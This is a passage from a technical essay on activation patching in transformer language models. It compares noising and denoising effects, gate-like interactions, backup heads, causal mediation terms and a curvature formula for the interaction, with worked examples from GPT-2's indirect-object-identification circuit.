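Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures can appear in real transformers as serially dependent components, such as an attention head that relies on an earlier one, and OR structures as parallel components. Parallel components don't always form an OR, however, since their effects can simply add. The link between serial components and AND needs a larger qualification.

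In a chain, the input feeds A, A feeds B, and B feeds the output. Only the input differs between the two prompts.

1. Noising A gives it a corrupted value. B recomputes from that value and the score falls to 0, so $N = 1$.
2. Denoising A gives it a clean value. B recomputes from that value and the score rises to 1, so $D = 1$.
3. Patching B sets the output directly, so $N = D = 1$ again.

Both sweeps find every link, although B depends entirely on A. An AND-like result occurs only when B also needs another input that the corruption has changed, so restoring A alone is not enough. In the Nobel example, that input was the embedding of "Peace", and the attention head passed the denoising test when the corrupted prompt kept that word.

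Noising alone can't distinguish a chain from an AND, even when both components are patched at once. In either structure, corrupting A, B or both lowers performance by 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They paired the S-Inhibition heads, which reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, with the earlier heads that pass them the position of the repetition. In all 36 pairs, corrupting both heads lowered performance by less than the sum of the separate drops. They call this a serial dependency and identify it with Heimersheim and Nanda's AND structures, but a chain would produce the same result.

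Denoising distinguishes a chain from an AND because the earlier link's $D$ is high in a chain and near zero in an AND. The earlier heads in the IOI circuit have $D$ near zero, so something else they need must also be corrupted.

The effect of changing the prompt pair fits this explanation. The rank correlation between $N$ and $D$ across GPT-2 small's heads was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it had three unrelated names. Three new names change which names are available to copy as well as whether any name repeats, so restoring a head that detects the repetition presumably supplies only part of what the later heads need.

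### Thresholds and saturation

Real components carry graded values, and the AND and OR gates have graded versions. Suppose two components each add 4 to the input of a logistic function, $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, when clean and 0 when corrupted. The rest of the network adds a constant to that input.

| Starting value | Score with both corrupted | Score with one clean | Score with both clean | $N/T$ | $D/T$ |
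|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 13% | 87% |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 50% | 50% |
| −6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 87% | 13% |

When the function starts at −2, one clean component takes it most of the way to its ceiling and the other adds little, so the two act as a graded OR. When it starts at −6, one clean component leaves it below the steep part of the curve and both are needed to pass it, which makes them a graded AND. In the middle row, the two contributions look additive. The components, connections and function are the same throughout, so the apparent gate depends on where the rest of the network sets the starting point.

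Mueller uses the saturating case to show how single-component experiments miss causes. Two neurons might each bring a later neuron close to its full activation, so removing either one makes little difference. In Mueller's example, one detects geography terms, the other detects political terms, and both promote country names. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions even though they respond to different things, which is a reason to test on varied inputs.

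Partial effects, such as the 13% in the table, stay visible in a continuous system. But Mueller points out that researchers usually keep only the components above a cut-off, which turns graded effects back into yes-or-no ones. With a cut-off of 20%, a noising sweep would discard both components in the top row.

The metric can also create a threshold that the network doesn't have. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and the model counts as correct when the difference is above 0. If the corrupted run scores −1, either head alone is enough to make the answer correct, so the pair looks like an OR. If the corrupted run scores −3, the model needs both heads and the pair looks like an AND. In both cases, $N$ and $D$ are 2 for each head when measured in logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that someone using accuracy or a similar metric can miss components that contribute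 but don't cross the threshold by themselves, or credit the whole effect to the one that happens to cross it. A gap between noising and denoising in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a gate unless there is also a gap in logit difference.

### Structures that neither direction finds

Suppose C works only if at least two of its three senders are clean. In the clean run all three are clean, so corrupting one leaves two and the score stays at 1. In the corrupted run none is clean, so restoring one gives C only one clean sender and the score stays at 0. Every sender has $N = 0$ and $D = 0$, like a component with no role in the task, so the sweeps find C but none of its senders.

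Patching pairs works in this small case, since corrupting any two senders removes the behaviour and restoring any two brings it back. In general, when C needs $k$ clean senders out of $n$, the score falls under noising only when $n - k + 1$ of them are corrupted together, and it rises under denoising only when $k$ are restored together. An AND has $k = n$, so single patches are enough for noising, and an OR has $k = 1$, so they are enough for denoising. When C needs five out of nine, both directions require patching five senders at once, and there are 126 possible sets of five.

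*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-out-of-three pattern in GPT-2 on the IOI task. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the value input of head L10H7 (which supplies the content the head copies), and from L10H7 to the output. With the rest of the model intact, deleting any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%. Deleting any two lowered it to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and deleting all three lowered it to 31.2%.

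The results closely match the ideal gate, but the experiment replaced the edges' values with zeros and included no denoising test. It also measured accuracy, and a single deletion could have shrunk the logit difference considerably without changing which name the model preferred. Guessing between two names would give 50% accuracy, so 31% suggests that the double deletions pushed the model towards the wrong name as well as removing information.

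Ordinary two-input gates can hide components too, once one gate feeds another. Take

$$C = (A_1 \vee A_2) \wedge A_3$$

Corrupting $A_1$ has no effect because $A_2$ keeps the OR on. Restoring $A_1$ in the corrupted run switches the OR on, but the behaviour doesn't return because $A_3$ is still corrupted. Both sweeps therefore miss $A_1$ and $A_2$, although corrupting the two together removes the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Corollary 1 avoids this case by assuming that the receiver connects directly to the output. That assumption will often fail in a network with dozens of layers, so combining the two sweeps finds more than either one alone but doesn't guarantee a complete list.

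### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation call the OR case overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defines an overdetermined event as one with multiple independently sufficient causes. If a grease fire and a lightning strike both set a house alight, removing either one would not have saved it, even though both contributed. Similarly, if intervening on a component leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the component may still have contributed to that behaviour.

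In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time and shatter it. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so the breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone. Removing one throw corresponds to noising one input of an OR, which leaves the output unchanged. Denoising corresponds to adding one throw when there were none, which is enough to break the bottle.

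In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's hits nothing. Billy's throw is a backup that would have worked without Suzy's. Interpretability researchers have found this pattern in language models, where some attention heads contribute little until others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of these backup heads as OR gates.

The comparison works for the primary component but not for a fully dormant backup. Suppose the primary is on whenever the input is clean, the backup switches on only if the input is clean and the primary is off, and either one alone can produce the behaviour.

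| Structure | Component | Value in the clean run | $N$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Either cause | on | 0 | 1 |
| Preemption | Primary | on | 0 | 1 |
| Preemption | Backup | off | 0 | 0 |

Noising the primary switches the backup on, so the score doesn't move. Denoising the primary restores the behaviour, but denoising the backup does nothing, because the value copied from the clean run is "off". Both directions therefore miss the backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and lack of effect under ablation as an irrelevant component, so no score that uses only these measurements from the intact model can distinguish the two.

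Mueller writes that simple ablations would discover the primary component. According to the table, they would miss it if the backup compensated fully, but compensation is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible. The visible share can be smaller. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28.

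An experimenter can expose a backup by removing the primary and testing every other component again. Holding the backup at its clean value while noising the primary instead reveals how much the primary contributes. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) take this approach from work on actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event, and call the component held fixed a witness. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives whenever Suzy doesn't throw. In the table above, noising the primary with the backup held at "off" gives $N = 1$.

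This method doesn't help with simultaneous causes. If both rocks hit and Billy's is held to what it actually did, the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) compares two versions of a forest fire with two possible causes, lightning and an arsonist. If either is enough to burn the forest, only the pair passes the test as a cause. If the fire needs both, each passes individually. The causal diagram has the same arrows in both cases, so knowing which components feed into which isn't enough to tell how they combine.

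### Mueller's recommendation

Mueller recommends using both positive and negative counterfactuals, which means switching off a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is inactive. A component counts as a cause if either removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. Mueller presents this as a generalisation of Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions.

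The generalisation matters for a dormant backup because a positive counterfactual forces the backup on, while denoising only copies its saved "off" value. But the experimenter has to choose the injected value, and an unnatural one could produce its effect through an unused pathway.

The recommendation also doesn't cover the two-out-of-three gate or the OR behind an AND, where no single change in either direction affects the score. Mueller accepts that finding every cause may require a search over sets of components. Testing all combinations is infeasible for a large model, so Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise.

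Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components to keep an experiment manageable, because the omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a method that misses redundant causes will consistently underreport those kinds.

### Evidence of redundancy in language models

According to Mueller's paper, researchers had found preemption in language models by 2024, but nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Mueller expected that several causes of one effect would usually add, so each would have a measurable effect by itself. In June 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, still wrote only that overdetermination and preemption "seem likely to be frequent".

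Several experiments have since found OR-like behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues labelled edges in GPT-2 small as OR edges if a denoising search found them and a noising search didn't. Removing one such edge had little effect on the model's output. This is partly a result of the labelling, since the noising search had already missed those edges. The stronger evidence is that OR edges into the same receiver nearly always came from components with the same function, whereas AND edges usually came from components with different functions.

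*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined pairs among ten heads on the IOI task and divided each pair's interaction into synergy and redundancy. Heads that detect a repeated token, paired with induction heads (which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one), scored 0.226 on redundancy and 0.000 on synergy, which is OR-like. Induction heads paired with S-Inhibition heads scored 0.383 on synergy and 0.003 on redundancy, which is AND-like. The experiment used mean ablation, so it has no denoised runs to complete the truth table.

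Work on factual recall has the opposite gap. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) identified alternative sequences of layers that can each recover an answer, then joined the early steps of one to the late steps of another. At least one hybrid sequence restored the answer on 35.4% of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 32.8% in a Qwen3 model. These results show that several sequences are sufficient, but an OR also requires the answer to survive when one of them is removed, which has to be tested separately.

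Chen, Jin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on whole subgraphs, and the results don't fit an OR. They found two subgraphs of GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges and only 96 in common, that each reached 100% accuracy on the IOI task with every other edge set to zero. If the two formed a simple OR, accuracy should have stayed high when either one was removed, but it fell to about 46% in both cases. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the other remaining edges may interfere with the surviving subgraph. The search also favoured subgraphs whose removal breaks the task, so it was unlikely to find a simple OR even if the model contained one.

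Other parallel routes do have additive effects, as Mueller expected. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) measured two routes by which a time reference in the prompt affects the fact a model recalls. Each route raised the right answer's logit margin when it was the only one available, and the sum of the two gains was close to the gain with both available. Together the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the effect in the unmodified models. Because the gains add, losing one route would still measurably lower the margin, unlike in an OR, even though either route carried useful information by itself for most queries.

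## The interaction term that separates noising from denoising

The noising effect $N$ measures a component against a clean bypass, and the denoising effect $D$ measures it against a corrupted one. Writing out both effects expresses the interaction in terms of the four runs:

$$I = N - D = (Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}) - (Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}})$$

$$I = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

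For the invented head with scores of 4.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, this gives $4.0 - 1.0 - 0.5 + 0.0 = 2.5$. A researcher who has run both sweeps already has all four numbers, so computing $I$ takes no further runs.

With the gate scores from the previous section, $I$ is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for an AND, $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for an OR, and $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + 0 = 0$ for an even sum. $I$ is positive when the component adds more to the score alongside a clean bypass, negative when it adds more alongside a corrupted one, and zero when it adds the same amount in both cases. Switching which prompt is treated as clean swaps $N$ and $D$, so it reverses the sign of $I$.

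The noised and denoised runs enter the formula in the same way, so the component and its bypass have the same interaction. This makes it hard to divide the total effect between them. For the invented head, the noising effects of the head and the bypass are 75% and 87.5% of $T$, a total of 162.5%. Their denoising effects are 12.5% and 25%, a total of 37.5%. The noising total exceeds 100% by $I/T = 62.5\%$ because it counts the interaction twice, and the denoising total falls short by the same amount because it leaves the interaction out.

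A positive $I$ doesn't always indicate an AND. Suppose a head pushes towards the wrong answer, so that restoring it in the corrupted run lowers the score by 2 ($D = -2$). In the clean run, other components offset half the harm, so corrupting the head raises the score by only 1 ($N = -1$). Then $I = +1$, although the head never helps produce the right answer. Two heads in the IOI circuit have this pattern. An $I$ of 0 doesn't rule out a gate either, since each sender in the two-out-of-three gate has $N = D = 0$.

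### The same quantities in causal mediation analysis

Epidemiologists were working on this problem long before activation patching was used on transformers. Causal mediation analysis asks how much of an exposure's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In an example from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001), a drug treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug is the exposure, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

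In a patching experiment, the prompt is the exposure, the component is the mediator and the score is the outcome. If $a$ is the clean prompt and $a'$ is the corrupted one, the noised run has score $Y(a, M(a'))$, where the prompt is $a$ but component $M$ has the value it takes on $a'$. The denoised run has score $Y(a', M(a))$.

| Mediation term | Definition | Patching quantity | Invented head |
|---|---|---|---|
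| Total effect | $Y(a) - Y(a')$ | $T$ | 4.0 |
| Pure indirect effect | $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | $D$ | 0.5 |
| Pure direct effect | $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | $D_{\text{bypass}}$ | 1.0 |
| Mediated interaction | $Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$ | $I$ | 2.5 |
| Total indirect effect | $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | $N$ | 3.0 |

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive these correspondences for transformers. The noising effect is the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction, and the total effect has three parts:

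$$N = D + I \qquad\qquad T = D + D_{\text{bypass}} + I$$

For the invented head, the second equation is $4.0 = 0.5 + 1.0 + 2.5$, so the interaction term accounts for more than half of the total effect.

Statisticians also use a four-part decomposition. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains that the extra part depends on an arbitrary reference level for the mediator and vanishes when that level is the value the mediator would take without the exposure. In patching, the corrupted activation is that value, so three parts are enough.

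Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate the interaction with two simplified diseases. In both, the mediator is damage that the exposure causes. High radiation exposure permanently damages the gonads, which can cause infertility after the exposure has ended. This is pure mediation, because the damage produces the outcome without the exposure. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. This is mediated interaction, because the damage produces the outcome only while the exposure continues.

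If each disease worked exactly this way, the radiation case would have $N = D = T$ and the reflux case would have $N = T$ but $D = 0$. Noising would give the same result for both, but denoising would distinguish them because it introduces the damage without the exposure.

The reflux case is an AND. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells another AND example, from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither works alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero and the whole treatment effect is interaction.

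Other interactions reverse the direction of an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite research in which drinking alcohol seemed to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Similarly, a name-copying head in the IOI circuit raises the score when a researcher restores it in the corrupted run but lowers the score in the clean run.

In the aspirin example, the denoised run corresponds to a patient who goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. Nobody can observe that amount without giving the drug. According to *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014), this difficulty led researchers to neglect such effects for nine years after Robins and Greenland pointed it out in 1992.

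Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the interaction as inflating or deflating the noising estimate. This is fair if the aim is to isolate what the component transmits by itself. But many epidemiologists count mediated interaction as part of the mediated effect, because it occurs only if the exposure changes the mediator. $N$, with the interaction included, measures how much of the behaviour the model would lose without the component's clean value.

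### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

The term "natural indirect effect" refers to $D$ in some papers and to $N$ in others. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect" in 1992, and Pearl kept their definition of the pure direct effect but renamed it the "natural" direct effect.

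Pearl also defined a natural indirect effect, which is different from Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect. Pearl holds the exposure at its reference value and changes only the mediator:

$$NIE_{\text{Pearl}} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') = D$$

Later authors gave the same name to the effect measured with the exposure present. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) defines it as $E\{Y(1, M(1))\} - E\{Y(1, M(0))\}$, which is $N$ (1 means exposed and 0 means unexposed). Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same definition because, they say, noising is more common in practice. *Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, keeps the name but adds that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele calls this quantity the total indirect effect.

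| Usage | Name for $D$ | Name for $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| VanderWeele | pure indirect effect | total indirect effect |
| Pearl | natural indirect effect | the indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |

The last entry in Pearl's row comes from a theorem in the 2001 paper. It states that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. In patching, the change runs from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and its natural direct effect is $D_{\text{bypass}}$. The reverse change starts from the clean prompt, so its natural indirect effect is $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a) = -N$. The theorem therefore becomes

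$$T = D_{\text{bypass}} - (-N) = D_{\text{bypass}} + N$$

which is the duality between necessity and the insufficiency of the rest.

Some authors define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, objects that an indirect effect defined this way doesn't describe the same change as the total and direct effects, so a researcher can't compare the mediated and unmediated effects under the same conditions.

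The objection also applies to statements about how much of a behaviour passes through a component. For the invented head, $T$ can be split in two ways. Splitting it into $N$ and $D_{\text{bypass}}$ puts 75% of the effect through the head and 25% around it, while splitting it into $D$ and $N_{\text{bypass}}$ puts 12.5% through the head and 87.5% around it. The first split assigns all the interaction to the head, and the second assigns it all to the bypass. Reporting $D$, $D_{\text{bypass}}$ and $I$ separately avoids choosing between them.

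### Interaction as curvature

$N$ and $D$ are equal whenever a component's effect doesn't depend on the state of the rest of the model. Pearl calls this property effect constancy and notes that linear systems have it but nonlinear ones generally don't. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this observation to derive a formula for the size of $I$ in a transformer.

Consider the residual stream at the point where component $M$ adds its output. Let $z'$ be the stream's value in the corrupted run, $\delta_M$ the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything else that reaches the stream at that point. Let $\Psi$ be the function that the rest of the network applies to turn the stream into a score. The four runs are then four values of $\Psi$:

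$$Y_{\text{corrupted}} = \Psi(z') \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{denoised}} = \Psi(z' + \delta_M)$$

$$Y_{\text{noised}} = \Psi(z' + \delta_B) \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{clean}} = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B)$$

These four points are the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Now move the component gradually from its corrupted value at $s = 0$ to its clean value at $s = 1$, and move the bypass in the same way with $t$. $D$ is the change in score as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 while $t$ stays at 0, and $N$ is the same change with $t$ at 1. The two can differ only if moving the bypass alters how steeply the score responds to the component. A second derivative measures that alteration, and adding it up over the parallelogram gives

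$$I = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B \qquad\qquad \bar{H} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \nabla^2 \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)\, ds\, dt$$

Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over the parallelogram. So $I$ is the component's change times the bypass's change, weighted by the average curvature of the downstream function in those two directions.

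The formula is exact for functions that are twice continuously differentiable, and the usual parts of a transformer (softmax, the GELU and SwiGLU activation functions, normalisation) all qualify. It also gives an upper limit:

$$|I| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The maximum is over the parallelogram.

In the logistic example from the previous section, two components each add 4 to the input of $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so $I$ is $4 \times 4 = 16$ times the average second derivative. The logistic curve bends upwards when $x$ is below zero and downwards when it is above.

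- Starting from −2, the four runs cover the range from −2 to 6, where the curve mostly bends downwards. The average second derivative is about −0.04 and $I$ is about −0.64, so the pair is OR-like.
- Starting from −6, they cover the range from −6 to 2, where the curve mostly bends upwards. $I$ is about +0.64 and the pair is AND-like.
- Starting from −4, the range is symmetric around zero. The upward and downward bends cancel and $I = 0$.

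In the last case, $N$ and $D$ agree even though the function is far from linear. A zero interaction means only that the curvature averages to zero between these four runs, and other prompts might give a nonzero interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give two conditions that each guarantee $I = 0$, even when $\Psi$ isn't differentiable. The first is that changing the prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unaffected, so $\delta_M$ or $\delta_B$ is zero. The second is that the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add. A linear downstream function meets the second condition, and so does the chain from the previous section. In the chain, the corrupted input still reaches later layers through the bypass, but those layers use it only through the patched component.

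Similar prompts also bring the two directions closer together, because $I$ scales roughly with the product of $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. If a narrower prompt pair halves both $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$, and the downstream function is smooth enough, then $N$ and $D$ roughly halve while $I$ falls to about a quarter. The gap between the directions therefore shrinks relative to the effects.

To check how $I$ grows with distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six heads from the IOI circuit and moved each head's patched activation in small steps from its clean value towards its corrupted value. The size of $I$ rose roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same along the path.

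The amount of computation after the component should matter too. A head in the last layer has only one MLP layer, a normalisation step and a linear map between it and the logits, so its effect on the logits should have little curvature. The three last-layer heads in the IOI circuit do have very small interactions, none larger than about 0.02.

### How far the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so we can judge the importance of $I$ by comparing the rankings that $N$ and $D$ produce. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head exactly, without the gradient approximations that faster methods use. They averaged $N$ and $D$ over prompts for each head, then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the two averages across all heads. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

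They did this for five tasks, counting IOI twice because they used two kinds of corrupted prompt. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Rank correlation of $N$ and $D$ |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In the subject–verb task, the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural or the reverse. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01.

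The study also covered GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL, and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 have no greater-than result because they don't produce a two-digit year ending as a single token. The correlations were lowest in the larger GPT-2 models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task. In those two cases, a head's rank under one direction barely predicts its rank under the other.

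Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how similar the two prompts are. The two IOI results are the best evidence for this, since the model, heads and task are the same and only the corrupted prompts differ. The comparison between tasks is less clear, because the greater-than prompts differ only in two digits, yet the correlation is about as low as for IOI with three new names. The curvature formula depends on how far the activations move and on the curvature of the later layers, and the number of changed words may not predict these well.

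Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Vig and colleagues (2020) found $N$ and $D$ approximately equal across heads on a gender bias dataset. They explain this by the small change in the prompt, which only swapped "she" for "he". But Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own correlation on a gender bias task was 0.603, which suggests much weaker agreement.

Both findings could be correct, because a rank correlation gives every head equal weight. If most heads have effects near zero, tiny differences can reorder them and lower the correlation even when $N$ and $D$ are nearly equal in absolute terms. This might also account for part of the drop in larger models, which have many more heads. A high correlation shows that the choice of direction has little effect on the ranking, but $I$ could still be large for every head.

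The interaction is mostly absent from Tracr models, which researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured $I$ in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, $|I|$ was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

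This happens because Tracr stores each program variable in a separate subspace of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that the corruption changed, as when it compares two counts; otherwise the effects add.

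A method that uses only noising or only denoising therefore loses very little on most Tracr programs. Its success there is poor evidence that it would find the same components in a trained language model, where noising and denoising often give different results.

### The sign reverses when two components are noised together

$I$ describes how a component interacts with its whole bypass. To find out how it interacts with one particular partner, a researcher can noise both at once and compare the result with the separate noising effects. Writing $N_{AB}$ for the noising effect of $A$ and $B$ together, the pairwise cross-interaction is

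$$X_{AB} = N_{AB} - N_A - N_B$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction term xINT. It is positive when the joint loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses and negative when the joint loss is less than that sum.

For an AND, corrupting either component removes the whole behaviour, so corrupting the other as well has no further effect and $X_{AB} = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. For an OR, corrupting either component alone has no effect, but corrupting both removes the whole behaviour, so $X_{AB} = 1 - 0 - 0 = +1$. These signs are opposite to those of $I$.

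The reversal comes from the order of subtraction. $I$ is the component's effect in clean surroundings minus its effect in corrupted surroundings. Rearranging the definition of the cross-interaction gives

$$X_{AB} = (N_{AB} - N_B) - N_A$$

The bracket is the effect of corrupting $A$ when $B$ is already corrupted, and $N_A$ is the effect when $B$ is clean, so $X_{AB}$ is the first effect minus the second. If $A$ and $B$ act in parallel and are the only parts that carry the difference between the prompts, then $B$ is effectively all of $A$'s bypass and $X_{AB} = -I$ exactly.

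Denoising the pair gives a third quantity, $D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$, which has the same sign as $I$ for both gates:

| Structure | $I$ for $A$ | Pair noised: $N_{AB} - N_A - N_B$ | Pair denoised: $D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| OR | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain (A feeds B) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Saying that two components have a "negative interaction" is therefore ambiguous without the formula or the direction of patching. The chain matches the AND only when the pair is noised.

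In a real network, $I$ and $X$ can also disagree because they measure interactions with different components. Several backup heads in the IOI circuit have a clearly negative $I$ but almost no cross-interaction with the heads they were thought to back up, so their $I$ must come from something else in the bypass.

The cross-interaction revealed an unexpected overlap in the greater-than task. Earlier work had described the first MLP layers of GPT-2 small, numbered from zero, as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. In a pure chain, every pair would have a negative cross-interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing each MLP's output with its average over the corrupted prompts:

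| Pair | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 |

The first four pairs fit the chain, but both pairs with a positive value include MLP 2. Removing MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, removing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. Each MLP seems to partly compensate for the loss of the other, which is OR-like behaviour. The signs were the same when the replacement values came from each pair's own corrupted prompt.

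The definition extends to larger sets. For any set $C$ of components,

$$N_C = \sum_{i \in C} N_i + \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq C \\ |S| \ge 2}} X_S = \sum_{i \in C} D_i + \sum_{i \in C} I_i + \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq C \\ |S| \ge 2}} X_S$$

where $X_S$ is the part of the joint effect that no smaller subset of $S$ accounts for. In the two-out-of-three gate, all the single effects and all three values of $I$ are zero. Noising any two senders removes the behaviour, so each pair has $X = +1$. Noising all three also costs exactly 1, so the three-way term has to be −2, which gives $0 + 3 - 2 = 1$.

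A set of $n$ components has $2^n - n - 1$ cross-interaction terms, which is 1,013 for ten components and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Noising and denoising every component one at a time does not directly measure any of these terms.

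## Both directions applied to a name-prediction circuit in GPT-2

Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is a good test of the two directions because researchers had worked out what many of the attention heads do years before anyone compared $N$ and $D$ head by head. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

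They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that appears twice and outputs the remaining one. To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the logits with path patching, looking first for heads that affect the output directly and then for heads that affect those. Each search used noising, with values patched in from a prompt with three unrelated names. This produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

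| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the repeated name's first mention to the next token |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look back from the second mention to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Record the same position by looking at the token after the first mention |
| S-Inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this record to the name movers, which then attend less to the repeated name |
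| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the remaining name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |

Wang and colleagues found the backups unexpectedly, when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output and kept the eight that now had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and belonged to no other group. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the repeated name, and one attends to that name's second mention and lowers its logit. They suspected that the backups exist because of dropout, which randomly switches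 off parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this.

### Every head patched in both directions

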